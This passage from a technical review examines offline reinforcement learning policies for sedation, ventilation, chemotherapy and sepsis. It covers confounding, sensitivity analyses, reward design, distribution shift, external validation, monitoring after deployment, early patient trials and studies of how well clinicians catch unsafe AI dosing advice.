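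Rhee is the study's only author and works for JLK, a medical AI company. Care in the registry left little room for improvement, since more than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation already received anticoagulants. The study also barely tested sequential decisions, because 98.3% of the policy's inputs were nearly identical at the two decisions. The null result is therefore weak evidence about treatments that staff adjust every hour. The warning about outcome-based rewards applies more widely, because DeepVent and the AI Clinician also learned from survival, which depends heavily on how ill patients were at the start.

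### Why the sensitivity check raised no alarm

The *E-value* measures how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to explain away a result. If $RR$ is the risk ratio between the treated and untreated groups, then

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

A risk ratio of 2 gives an E-value of about 3.4, which means an unrecorded cause would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome by risk ratios of at least 3.4 to account for the whole effect. Rhee obtained an E-value of 18.4 for the apparent gain of +0.0101. An E-value that high would normally suggest a very robust finding.

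According to the paper, the E-value check covers only unrecorded causes, so it cannot detect when the analysis handles a recorded factor badly. Severity was in the data and affected the result through the reward.

How the E-value was calculated matters at least as much. Rhee converted the difference in policy value into a risk ratio by taking the exponential of the gain divided by its standard error. An E-value of 18.4 implies a risk ratio of about 9.4, which is absurdly large for a gain of 0.06 points on a seven-level scale. The conversion measures how repeatable the estimate is, not how large the effect is. Treating all 15 repeated runs as independent, instead of only the three random starts, raises the E-value from 18 to 302 without changing the gain. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and that its result is probably too high.

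Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding, who introduced the E-value in 2017, suggested a different conversion for continuous outcomes, $RR \approx e^{0.91d}$, where $d$ is the difference in standard deviations. Three-month scores in the registry have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so $d$ is about 0.036 and the E-value is about 1.2. By that calculation, even a weak unrecorded cause could produce the whole gain, and the check would have flagged the result.

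### Checking whether treated patients were comparable

Medical statisticians often check *covariate balance* before they trust a comparison of treatments. They weight each patient by 1 divided by the estimated probability of the treatment that patient received, then check whether the weighted groups are similar. In the drug example, each of the 200 treated mild cases gets a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$, and each of the 800 treated severe cases gets $1/0.8 = 1.25$. The weights for each severity add up to 1,000, so the weighted treated group is half mild and half severe, as is the weighted untreated group. If a poor model put every probability at 0.5, all the weights would be 2 and the treated group would still be 80% severe.

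Spear and colleagues note that studies of offline reinforcement learning for sepsis and ventilation had not reported this check. Many sepsis studies use the same treatment choices and time steps as the AI Clinician, with a choice among 25 combinations every four hours, for up to 18 decisions. Spear and colleagues applied the check to this arrangement but did not test the published policies. The later studies they considered had not estimated how likely doctors were to choose each treatment, so Spear and colleagues built their own models. On test patients, the model for all 25 combinations scored 0.48 out of 1 on a measure that weights every combination equally.

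When treatment involves several decisions, the check compares patients who received different sequences of treatment, and the weights multiply together across decisions. On test patients, weighting made the groups more alike for only the first two decisions, or eight hours of treatment. When the researchers reduced the options to five levels of fluid, the improvement lasted for four decisions. After that, the weighted groups were no more alike than the unweighted ones, and were often less alike.

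The model of doctors' choices may have been wrong or lacked something important, or the check itself may have been too noisy. With 25 options, there are 625 possible sequences after two decisions and 15,625 after three, which leaves very few patients in each group. Spear and colleagues found direct evidence of noise. In the training data, which had more patients, balance improved for three decisions, but when they cut the training set to the size of the test set, the improvement lasted no longer than in the test set. They therefore leave open whether the studies or the diagnostics are at fault.

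Standard ways of limiting large weights made matters worse by hiding the failure. One is to cap the weights. Suppose the cap is 100 and doctors chose each treatment with a probability of about 0.2. After three decisions every weight would be about 125, so the cap would apply to everyone and all patients would count equally. The check would then repeat the unweighted comparison, but it could look as if balance had held for the whole course. Dividing by the total of the weights, as weighted importance sampling does, had a similar effect.

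Part of the reported failure also comes from how the researchers measured the difference between groups. They used a common rule that the standardised difference should be below 0.25, but they divided the difference by its standard error instead of by the spread among patients. By that measure, even two large, perfectly randomised groups would differ by about 0.8 on average. The researchers concede that the usual threshold may not apply to their measure. Their other criterion, whether weighting helps at all, is more informative.

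Good balance would not rule out hidden confounding either. Spear and colleagues present the check partly as a test for it, but a correct model of how treatment depends on the recorded factors will balance those factors even if an unrecorded one differs greatly between the groups. If a hospital recorded age but not severity, and the two were unrelated, age would balance perfectly while 80% of the treated group would still be severely ill. FQE doesn't use these weights, so it can succeed where they fail, but it also requires the records to include the same causes of treatment.

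### Less pain, more deaths?

Rewarding a policy only for something that treatment changes quickly, such as blood pressure in the propofol study, is risky because a treatment can improve the short-term measure and cause harm later. Short-term measures are appealing as rewards because final outcomes depend so much on the original illness.

Joel Romero-Hernández and Oscar Camara examined this danger in *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*. They point out that earlier sedation policies were trained on rewards for vital signs, pain, ventilation or blood pressure, and none of those rewards explicitly included survival. A policy rewarded only for low reported pain may learn to sedate patients heavily, because deeply sedated patients report little pain.

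They used 47,144 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV to train two policies that set hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine, another sedative. Both came from a method similar to TD3+BC, with an added network that summarises the patient's history. Over a stay of $T$ hours, the undiscounted reward is

$$-\,w_{\text{pain}}\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\frac{\text{pain}_t}{\text{maximum pain}} \;-\; w_{\text{death}}\,[\text{death within 30 days of discharge}]$$

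The reward for the pain-only policy gave death no weight ($w_{\text{death}} = 0$), while the reward for the joint policy weighted death ten times as heavily as pain ($w_{\text{death}} = 10\,w_{\text{pain}}$). With $w_{\text{pain}} = 1$, a patient who survives with pain averaging half the maximum scores −0.5 under both rewards. A patient who dies, with pain averaging a fifth of the maximum, scores −10.2 under the joint reward but −0.2 under the pain-only reward, which is higher than the survivor's score.

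The researchers then compared each policy's doses with the doses clinicians gave test patients. On average, both policies' doses were close to the clinicians', and closer agreement with either policy was associated with less pain. But patients whose doses were closer to the pain-only policy's died more often (a weak rank correlation of 0.119, on a scale from −1 to 1), while those whose doses were closer to the joint policy's died less often (a modest correlation of −0.316).

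The difference came largely from patients with many other illnesses. As the number of these illnesses rose, the pain-only policy recommended more opioid and less propofol than the clinicians gave, and the joint policy did the reverse. For one patient with a very high illness score, the joint policy recommended less opioid than the clinicians used, which fits guidelines for frail patients.

These results don't prove that the pain-only policy would kill patients or that the joint policy would save them. The pain-only policy's doses resembled those given to patients with more illnesses, who die more often whatever they receive. The joint policy's result comes partly from how it was trained. Even if doses had no effect on survival, dying patients would receive different doses from recovering ones, so a policy penalised for deaths would learn the doses typical of survivors. Test patients who received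 those doses would then also survive more often. The network that summarised patients' histories had also been trained to predict death, which made survivors easier to recognise.

Romero-Hernández and Camara describe their findings as preliminary associations. They did not estimate how patients would have fared under either policy, and they leave that to later work, along with data from several hospitals and prospective studies with clinicians. The study does show that two policies can look equally acceptable on pain and on average agreement with clinicians, yet treat the sickest patients in opposite ways.

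As with DeepVent, discounting makes survival count less in early decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the penalty for a death at the end of a ten-day stay has only about 9% of its full weight on the first day.

### What each remedy assumes

The most direct remedy is to record more of what guides clinicians, such as the bleeding an anaesthetist sees or the frailty an oncologist notices. This works only if clinicians can put their reasons into words and have time to enter them before they know the outcome. Records can also omit treatments. *Learning from the Unseen* (2026) reanalysed sepsis records from MIMIC-III with a method that allows for unrecorded treatment, and suggests that doing so may change how policies compare. But the method must use a later measurement from the patient as a stand-in for the missing information, so its results depend on how good that stand-in is.

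More data can also do harm if it comes from after the treatment decision, as the discharge scores in the stroke study may have. One protection is *target trial emulation*, which Spear and colleagues say researchers in this field have neglected. Researchers write down the trial they want to run, including who would enter and when treatment would start, and then imitate it with the records. This helps keep later information out of the comparison, but it can't account for a cause that nobody recorded.

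When the records may omit important causes, researchers can calculate a range of possible results instead of one score. A common method assumes that an unrecorded factor can multiply the odds of receiving a treatment by at most $\Gamma$. If the policy does better than the clinicians across the whole range, hidden bias up to that strength would not erase its advantage. Researchers can't determine the right $\Gamma$ from the records, so someone has to judge it. In the drug example, severity raises the odds of treatment from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16.

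The range also widens quickly when hidden factors can affect every decision. With $\Gamma = 1.5$, the weight given to a patient could be wrong by a factor of up to 1.5 at each decision, or about 1,500 over 18 decisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes applications to sepsis treatment and to a trial in autistic children. The comparisons held up to a $\Gamma$ above 5 when only one chosen decision could be confounded, but became uninformative at about 1.5 when every decision could be. Assuming that only one decision is confounded may suit a choice such as when to start a vasopressor, but it is hard to defend for ventilator settings that staff adjust all day.

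Choosing $\Gamma$ too cautiously can also hide the benefits of better treatment. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) tested a robust method on simulated sepsis patients, some of whom had diabetes that was hidden from the algorithm. Ignoring the diabetes gave inaccurate estimates, especially for the diabetic patients. The robust method overestimated the hidden bias for patients without diabetes, and so understated how much they could have gained from better treatment. Where coverage is poor, Steier's survey of theoretical guarantees, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), recommends using intervals rather than single estimates and delaying deployment until researchers can collect more data.

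Randomised trials prevent confounding by assigning treatments at random, and some randomise patients again at later decisions, which suits sequential policies. The comparisons in such data are reliable for training a policy if its patients resemble those in the trial and the trial included the treatments it recommends. The second condition is hard to meet because the 343 combinations of ventilator settings that DeepVent uses allow 117,649 sequences over two decisions, and a trial could cover only a few carefully chosen ones. Researchers can also use existing trials to check analyses of patient records. If an analysis finds that a treatment of proven benefit does harm, as the stroke registry analysis seemed to for anticoagulants, its findings on untested treatments shouldn't be trusted.

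Clinicians can help choose a reward that reflects both what a treatment can change and the harm it may cause later, as they did for IntelliLung's ventilation policies. This assumes they know which short-term measures lead to outcomes patients care about, and the AI Clinician's creators had good reason to doubt that for sepsis. Choosing a better reward also does not remove confounding, because even a well-chosen outcome can still depend mainly on how ill the patient was.

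Somebody must also decide how much weight each part of the reward gets. Romero-Hernández and Camara tried several weights for pain and death, and report choosing their final settings by how well the networks fitted held-out data. Fit to held-out data is a reasonable basis for choosing a learning rate, but patients and the people who treat them should decide how much pain relief would justify a higher risk of death.

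## Does a policy hold up when patients, hospitals or practice change?

A policy may correctly learn which treatments helped the patients in its training records and still fail when a hospital uses it. *Distribution shift* is a difference in patients, treatments, timing or measurements between those records and actual use. Some shifts have outside causes, and others result from the policy's own treatment choices.

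### Four kinds of shift

Shiranthika's chemotherapy policy learned only from patients who had between six and 15 cycles of treatment. At the first cycle, nobody knows which patients will have to stop before the sixth, so in use the policy would also set doses for the kind of patient excluded from its training data.

Patients in Cai and colleagues' propofol records received the opioid sufentanil, which influenced their policy's doses more than any other input. Li and colleagues studied operations in Seoul that used another opioid, remifentanil. If a hospital that uses remifentanil adopted Cai and colleagues' policy unchanged, the sufentanil input would stay at zero. The policy would then dose propofol as if patients had received no opioid, so the doses could be too high.

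**Different measurements or timing.** Peine and colleagues warn that some of the laboratory values VentAI learned from might not be available immediately at the bedside. A database may file a blood result under the time when a nurse took the sample, even if the laboratory reported it an hour later. A policy trained on such records expects a number that doesn't exist yet. (Averaging records over blocks of several hours creates a similar mismatch.)

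A policy can itself change the conditions it has to treat. VentAI chose breaths of 2.5 to 5 mL/kg about 50 times as often as clinicians did. After a day of such small breaths, a patient may have a carbon dioxide level that clinicians would have corrected much earlier, and VentAI then has to choose the next setting for a condition that its training records hardly contain.

This last problem can arise on the first day of use, even in the hospital that supplied the records. Testing on more records from ordinary care can't reveal it, because those records only show conditions that arose under clinicians' treatment choices. Limits on the whole course of treatment, like those of Yan and colleagues, are meant to prevent it.

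### How small errors add up

If a policy makes a serious error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each decision, independently each time, the chance of at least one error in $T$ decisions is

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

The propofol records average 220 one-minute decisions per operation. The ventilation policies of Yousuf and colleagues use hourly steps, and VentAI and DeepVent use four-hour steps.

| Treatment | Decisions | Chance of an error if $\varepsilon$ = 0.1% | If $\varepsilon$ = 1% |
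|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol, one average operation | 220 | 20% | 89% |
| Ventilation for a week, hourly | 168 | 15% | 82% |
| Ventilation for a week, every four hours | 42 | 4% | 34% |
| Chemotherapy for six months | 13 | 1% | 12% |

Errors may also lead to further errors. Suppose the first one puts the patient in a condition unlike any in the records, and every later decision is then wrong too. The expected number of wrong decisions is roughly

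$$\varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

For a week of hourly ventilation decisions at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1%, that is about 14, compared with 0.17 if errors were independent. Doubling the length of treatment roughly quadruples the first figure.

This is close to the worst case. A policy that responds to measurements can often recover from an error, and a clinician who notices the problem can often correct it. If each error led to six hours of wrong settings before the patient returned to a familiar condition, the expected number would be about one. But retrospective tests, including the one for the propofol policy, usually leave out this accumulation.

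A chemotherapy policy makes only 13 decisions, so it has little opportunity to drift in this way, and the oncologist sees the patient between doses. New patients, new drugs and different tests are larger dangers. Shiranthika's training data contained no oxaliplatin, so her policy would have no sound basis for dosing it in a hospital that uses it routinely. Having fewer decisions also doesn't make each one safer, because a wrong dose can't be taken back and the next chance to adjust it may be two weeks away.

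### Moving from one database to another

VentAI had one of the larger external tests, on 25,086 ventilation periods that eICU's hospitals recorded in 2014 and 2015. It scored 84.1, close to its 83.3 on MIMIC-III, and again changed settings more often than clinicians did.

Patients in eICU had a much lower average organ failure score on admission than those in MIMIC-III (2.3 compared with 5.6), yet a slightly higher share of them died in hospital (13.2% compared with 11.1%). The databases probably record organ failure differently, in which case the policy could receive the same score for patients who are not equally ill. The average breath was also smaller in eICU (7.5 mL/kg compared with 8.3), so clinicians had already made part of the change that VentAI recommends.

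The comparison with clinicians is weaker than VentAI's stable score makes it look. The clinicians' score of 51.1 appears to come from MIMIC-III alone. In eICU, a hospital mortality of 13.2% gives an average reward of 73.6 before discounting, which would reduce VentAI's lead from 33 points to about 10. The outcome also changed, because eICU has no data on 90-day mortality, so a patient who died a week after leaving hospital counts as a survivor.

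Roggeveen, El Hassouni and colleagues (2020), in *Transatlantic transferability of a new reinforcement learning model for optimizing haemodynamic treatment*, tested a sepsis policy trained on MIMIC on AmsterdamUMCdb, a Dutch intensive-care database. The patients and the doctors' treatment differed markedly between the two databases, but the policy's estimated score was higher than the doctors' in both. Like the AI Clinician, it used more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors did. It also adjusted the intensity of treatment to how ill patients were, which the researchers took as a sign of safe behaviour. The scores were retrospective estimates in both databases, so they do not show whether Dutch patients would benefit from the policy.

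*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) has since used the Dutch database for a different kind of test. It developed a reward model on MIMIC-IV, applied it without further training to 4,404 Amsterdam patients, and then trained new policies on the Dutch data. This tests whether the reward model carries over to Amsterdam, but not whether a policy trained in Boston would work there. One check was whether the reward correlated with outcomes such as mortality, but it could do so just by reflecting how ill patients were.

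Even for this transfer, the researchers had to train a version of the reward model without four of the original variables, because AmsterdamUMCdb lacked them. One of the four was prothrombin time, a measure of how quickly blood clots. Peine and colleagues found that it was the second most influential input to VentAI, so a hospital with records like Amsterdam's would have to guess it for every patient.

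Moving a policy between departments can cause similar problems. In *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care*, Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the AI Clinician in emergency departments, where doctors make some of the pivotal decisions about sepsis. They considered it unclear whether the data recorded there are adequate for such policies. The AI Clinician uses 48 measurements, but a patient who arrived 20 minutes ago may have little more than a blood pressure on file.

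Yousuf and colleagues reduced this problem by using only inputs found in all three of their databases, two American and one Swiss. The policy therefore can't use a measurement that one of them lacks, however informative. They also pooled the databases before splitting patients into training and test sets, so they tested the policy only on hospital systems it had also been trained on. Training on the two American databases and testing on the Swiss one would have been a harder test, and more useful to a hospital outside all three.

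### PEEP in Boston and Aachen

Ventilator settings can differ widely between hospitals. The changes that Peine and colleagues report for VentAI imply that clinicians in MIMIC-III, a Boston dataset, set PEEP between 9 and 11 cmH₂O in about 5.5% of decisions and at 11 or above in about 4%. In the data of Yu and colleagues, intensivists in Aachen chose 9 to 11 about 28% of the time and 11 to 13 about as often. PEEP of 9 cmH₂O or more therefore made up less than a tenth of decisions in Boston but more than half in Aachen. Some of the gap may come from differences in the patients or the type of ventilation.

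T-CQL, the policy that Yu and colleagues trained on the Boston records, mostly recommends a PEEP of 5 to 10. Its inputs don't include the current ventilator settings, because it sets them. Suppose two patients both have an arterial oxygen pressure of 80 mmHg, one at a PEEP of 6 and the other at 12. If their other measurements and recent history are also alike, T-CQL can't distinguish them, although the second patient's lungs are probably much worse. It might recommend 6 for both. This would seldom matter in Boston, where few patients were on 12, but in Aachen it could halve a patient's PEEP in one step and let parts of the lung collapse.

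Adding the current settings to the inputs would let the policy distinguish the two patients, but it would still have few Boston examples from which to learn how to treat the second. We also can't tell from the two sets of records which hospital is right. Yu and colleagues call the Aachen approach more aggressive, which could mean that it harms some lungs or that Boston's doctors were too cautious.

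### Why a second hospital is a weaker test for a policy

External validation is a standard test for models that diagnose or predict disease. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, for example, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's sepsis prediction model in the emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. Researchers can usually check nearly all of such a model's predictions against the new hospital's records, because each patient either developed sepsis or didn't, although deciding who had it takes some judgement.

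A policy's recommendation can't be checked against a patient's outcome if the doctor did something else. When T-CQL recommends a PEEP of 6 and the doctor sets 12, the records contain only the result of 12. Adding records from more hospitals doesn't help if no doctor there tried what the policy recommends.

Two hospitals can also share confounding by indication. If doctors in both give a life-saving drug mostly to severely ill patients, and neither database records severity, the drug can look harmful in both. A policy that wrongly withholds the drug would then pass external validation.

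Differences in practice make it risky to transfer a policy between hospitals, but they can help in evaluating it. Aachen's records contain many patients treated at a PEEP of 12, so they can provide evidence about that setting that Boston's can't. Comparing the two hospitals' patients directly would still be unsafe, because they differ in more than PEEP.

External validation works better when the policy makes one simple choice that doctors often make both ways. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* reviews a study that derived a rule for when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Between 9% and 75% of patients in the validation datasets were on a ventilator, compared with 35% of those used to derive the rule. Doctors started vasopressin in 20% to 48% of the validation patients, depending on the dataset, so every dataset contained plenty of examples of both choices. The learned rule scored higher than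 a policy trained to copy the doctors. Unrecorded differences between the patients could still explain this, but the result doesn't depend on treatments that very few patients received.

### Retraining and monitoring after introduction

One response is to retrain the policy at each hospital. Roggeveen and colleagues note that most hospitals lack the data and expertise to develop such a model, which is why they wanted to transfer one. A unit that ventilates 500 patients a year would need four years to collect data on 2,000, and its practice may change in that time. Cai and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. This makes more data available, but a shared model can still blend practices that should stay separate, such as high PEEP in one hospital and low PEEP in another.

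Retraining also produces a new policy, so a trial showing that the original was safe wouldn't automatically apply if the new version recommends different doses. The hospital would need at least to compare the two versions' recommendations for the same patients and have clinicians examine the largest differences.

Peine and colleagues say that hospitals must continuously monitor a policy's performance. Its inputs are the quickest thing to monitor. A sudden rise in missing prothrombin times, or a sufentanil input that is always zero, should trigger an alarm within days. Detectors of unfamiliar patients check for unusual inputs one patient at a time. Neither method works if the inputs look normal but patients now respond differently, for example because the hospital has adopted a drug that the policy doesn't account for.

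Some of those changes may show up when clinicians override the policy's recommendations. If anaesthetists start lowering most of its doses in one type of surgery, they have probably noticed something. A falling override rate is harder to interpret, because the recommendations could have improved or clinicians could have stopped checking them. Recording a short reason for each override would help.

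Patients' outcomes matter most but take longest to assess. Suppose mortality among ventilated patients has been 25% and the policy raises it to 30%. At the usual 5% significance level, a hospital would need to treat about 610 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. At 500 patients a year, that takes nearly 15 months, and by then the policy would have caused about 30 deaths.

A hospital therefore can't wait for a clear difference in mortality before withdrawing the policy. It could instead suspend the policy after a set number of serious events, such as dangerously low oxygen soon after a recommended change, or whenever it replaces a drug or monitor that the policy depends on. The hospital should set these criteria before introducing the policy, since staff who rely on it may find reasons to keep it running. Staff also need to stay practised in the treatment they would return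 to if the policy were suspended.

### Learning from records made under the policy

Once a policy is in use, it affects the records used to train the next one. Suppose doctors used to give dose A to 70% of patients in a given clinical state and dose B to the other 30%. If the hospital introduces a policy that always recommends A, and doctors follow it 95% of the time, only 5% of new patients in that state will receive B.

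If the hospital retrains the policy with CQL on the new records alone, the method treats B as an unusual dose. By the CQL formula given earlier, a policy trained on the old records would recommend B only if its outcomes were better than A's by about $0.95\alpha$. With the new records, the difference has to be about $9.5\alpha$. This tenfold increase is due entirely to the policy's own earlier advice.

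The few patients who still receive B are also a poor sample, because their doctors had a reason to override the policy. If they were sicker than the records show, B will look worse than it is. Agreement with clinicians also becomes misleading, because the doctors in the new records were mostly following the policy. A retrained version that repeats the same mistakes will therefore appear to match clinical practice closely.

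Hospitals can limit the damage by keeping the older records in the training data and by storing what the policy recommended, which version recommended it and whether the clinician accepted it. Where clinicians consider two doses equally acceptable, a hospital could, with ethical approval, let the system choose between them at random. That would keep both doses in the records, and the system could store the exact probability of each choice for later use in importance sampling.

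## What supervision by clinicians and trials on patients have shown

Only three of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed went on to treat patients. The review lists six studies of mechanical ventilation and one of chemotherapy, but none of these seven treated patients. It lists no study of propofol during surgery.

The choice of data may help explain why so few of the 50 studies led to a human trial. Thirty-six used some version of MIMIC, and none of those led to one. The three teams that treated people had all collected records in their own clinics, where they also had patients to treat and colleagues who could supervise the treatment. They studied a brain implant for Parkinson's disease, insulin for type 2 diabetes, and bladder training after prostate surgery.

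### Three small trials

| Treatment | Patients | Length | Supervision | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain stimulation | 4 | Sessions of 5 to 20 minutes at monthly visits | Clinical experts watched every session | 20% to 55% less stimulation energy |
| Insulin | 16 | 5 days | Doctors decided whether to adopt each recommendation | Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
| Bladder and pelvic floor training | 16 | 3 months | Clinicians reviewed uncertain recommendations | Median daily leaks fell from 7 to 4 |

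Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain to reduce the tremor and slowness of Parkinson's disease. Standard devices use a fixed pulse strength, which drains the battery and can impair speech. Gao, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment*, trained policies to adjust the strength every two seconds in response to a brain rhythm that the disease makes stronger. A policy could choose any strength from zero up to the patient's usual setting, so it could undertreat a patient but not exceed the strength clinicians already used.

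Gao and colleagues first collected data with a controller that chose strengths at random, above a minimum set for patients' safety and comfort, rather than relying on records of ordinary care. Random choices provide good coverage and prevent confounding by indication, advantages that hospital records usually lack. After each monthly visit, the researchers added the new sessions to the patient's records and trained again, so each policy could learn from what had happened when earlier policies were in control. The propofol, ventilation and chemotherapy policies learned only from clinicians' choices and have not been corrected in this way.

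The policies controlled stimulation for about 15 hours in total and used significantly less energy than constant stimulation in every patient. Most comparisons of the brain rhythm, hand speed, tremor and patients' own ratings showed no significant difference, and Gao and colleagues concluded that the policies were no less effective. That conclusion is too strong, because a test on so few sessions can easily miss a real difference. To show that a treatment is no worse, researchers must decide beforehand how much loss of benefit they would accept, and then rule out a larger one. Most measures did differ clearly when the stimulator was off, so the tests would probably have detected a very large loss of benefit. None of the five measures covered side effects such as speech problems, and a 20-minute session gives little evidence about a whole day of activity and medication.

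The trial also allowed a rare comparison of retrospective scores with results in patients. Gao and colleagues scored six policies per patient, using a model trained to predict the patient's brain rhythm and end-of-session results. The model generally ranked the policies better than importance sampling did. But its training data included random stimulation strengths, so a similar model trained on ordinary hospital records might do worse.

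Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed the policy for the insulin trial from the records of 12,981 inpatients in Shanghai, as described in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. The policy learned partly by imitating doctors and partly by planning ahead in a learned model of the patient's glucose. They first compared it with 15 doctors on 40 past patients, using an expert panel's doses as the reference. The policy's average error was 1.18 units of insulin, compared with 1.46 for doctors with up to three years' experience, 1.27 for those with four to seven years, and 0.95 for those with at least eight. Specialists then judged the policy's advice at the bedside for 20 patients before the trial began.

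In the trial, doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. Patients' glucose was in the target range 61% of the time on the first day and 86% on the last. Time below the range stayed at about 1%, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, meaning low blood sugar that needs clinical treatment.

The results are encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group. The patients were admitted specifically to control their glucose and ate hospital meals under specialist supervision, so their glucose would probably have fallen anyway. None of the 16 patients had severe hypoglycaemia, but with so few patients the true five-day risk could still be as high as 17% at the 95% confidence level. The doctors also rejected about one recommendation in ten, and the effects those doses would have had are unknown, so the safety record reflects both the policy and the doctors' decisions.

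In the third trial, 16 men used an app that adjusted their pelvic floor exercises, drinking and toilet times. Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence*, trained the app's policy on the bladder diaries of 150 patients. They rewarded the policy for keeping patients engaged and avoiding abrupt changes, but left leakage out of the reward because it responds slowly and differently in each patient. Leakage fell, but all the men were within six months of surgery, when many recover without an app. Fan and colleagues call their findings exploratory and draw no conclusion about whether the app works.

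The three trials treated 36 people in total, and none randomly assigned patients to the policy or usual care. They show that a team can run such a policy for a short time under close supervision, but they can't show that patients do better with it.

### Why these treatments came first

The three treatments have features that make a first trial easier. Staff can reverse or reduce the effects of a bad choice, and they know what to do if something goes wrong. With stimulation and insulin, they also find out quickly that something has gone wrong. Propofol shares most of these features, ventilation some, and chemotherapy very few.

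| Treatment | First sign of an effect | Response to a bad decision | Harm that may appear later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain stimulation | Seconds | Return to the usual strength | Side effects of longer use |
| Insulin | Hours | Give sugar and lower the next dose | Complications of poor control |
| Propofol | Minutes | Stop the pump, support breathing and blood pressure | Awareness that the patient reports afterwards |
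| Ventilation | Minutes for blood oxygen | Restore the earlier setting | Lung injury over days |
| Chemotherapy | Days to weeks | Treat the side effects and wait | Nerve damage, tumour growth, death |

Propofol dosing is the most promising of the three applications, because an anaesthetist is already in the room with the equipment to rescue the patient, and because Moore and colleagues have shown in volunteers that a controller trained on a simulated patient can run the infusion pump.

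Larger breaths from a ventilator can raise blood oxygen quickly but injure the lungs slowly, so a short trial might record only the improvement. Ventilation trials therefore also need to track lung pressure and follow patients long after the policy has stopped.

In chemotherapy, the supervising clinician has plenty of time to review a dose before the patient receives it, but almost no way to remedy a wrong dose afterwards. Reviewing each dose beforehand therefore has to prevent most of the harm that monitoring and rescue prevent in anaesthesia.

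### Whether doctors stop unsafe advice

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested how well doctors supervise AI treatment advice. The researchers put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, a working monitor and a researcher who played the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then showed a recommendation, and the doctor could change the prescription. The doctors believed the advice came from an AI system, but the researchers had written it. Four of the six recommendations were safe, and the other two were extreme overdoses or underdoses.

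The researchers asked doctors whether they would step in if a machine were about to carry out the recommendation. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for unsafe advice, but this includes cases in which the doctor let the advice stand and asked for a senior opinion. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some of those requests may not have been prompted by the unsafe dose. Junior doctors asked more often than senior ones (70% compared with 28%), so the safeguard they provide depends on having someone to ask.

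Even 83% is probably higher than a hospital should expect, because a third of the recommendations were unsafe, the errors were extreme, and the doctors were not under time pressure. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that using extreme doses may have made the advice easier to reject. A related paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. It would be much harder to spot a dose 40% too high from a policy that had given sensible advice for weeks.

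Bad advice can also influence a doctor who doesn't fully accept it. After unsafe recommendations, doctors' vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.01 after safe ones. Some of that difference arises because unsafe doses were further from what the doctors had first prescribed. Fluid doses shifted less after unsafe advice (40 ml an hour) than after safe advice (80 ml an hour).

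Each recommendation came with four explanations: how much better the system rated its choice than the alternatives, how the dose would change the predicted risk of death, which measurements mattered most, and which past patients had most influenced the advice. The 19 doctors whose eye-tracking glasses worked looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but they paid no more attention to the explanations and didn't go back to the chart or the monitor to find out what was wrong. Every doctor had the explanations available, so the experiment couldn't show whether the explanations improved decisions, but it does suggest that hospitals shouldn't count on doctors to consult them when the advice is unsafe.

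Colleagues can also weaken a doctor's supervision. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to persuade the doctor to let the recommendation go ahead. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, gave in.

The results of a larger experiment were more favourable. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* tested 228 American critical care doctors on six difficult sepsis decisions, using a system whose advice was often poor in such cases. Doctors who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice, so they corrected many of the system's mistakes. Doctors who received less prescriptive advice chose the best treatment only 42.9% of the time. This suggests that designs that list several acceptable treatments and leave the choice to the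 clinician also need testing, even though they may seem safer.

The same study found that the system's advice improved on the original doctors' decisions across 6,928 past patients, but was significantly worse in complex cases. Doctors may want help most in those cases. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, researchers showed a sepsis case to three physicians and two other practitioners. The five were sceptical about using AI for routine steps such as the first fluids, but more open to using it to choose vasopressors or manage fluids later. Five people are too few to represent the profession, but if others feel the same way, doctors will rely on a policy most where it has the least data to learn from.

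### When a dose changes every minute

Festor and colleagues allowed about seven minutes of review per patient. A propofol policy that sets a new rate every minute doesn't leave time for such a review. If an anaesthetist spent ten seconds checking each of the 220 rates in an average operation, the checks would take 37 minutes, during which the anaesthetist would be watching the screen instead of the patient.

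Small lapses also add up. Suppose 1% of a policy's doses are unsafe and the supervisor misses 17% of those, as in the simulated ward. If errors and lapses are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe dose gets through during the operation is

$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.17)^{220} \approx 31\%$$

Over 13 doses of chemotherapy, the same calculation gives about 2%, though each of those errors is harder to correct.

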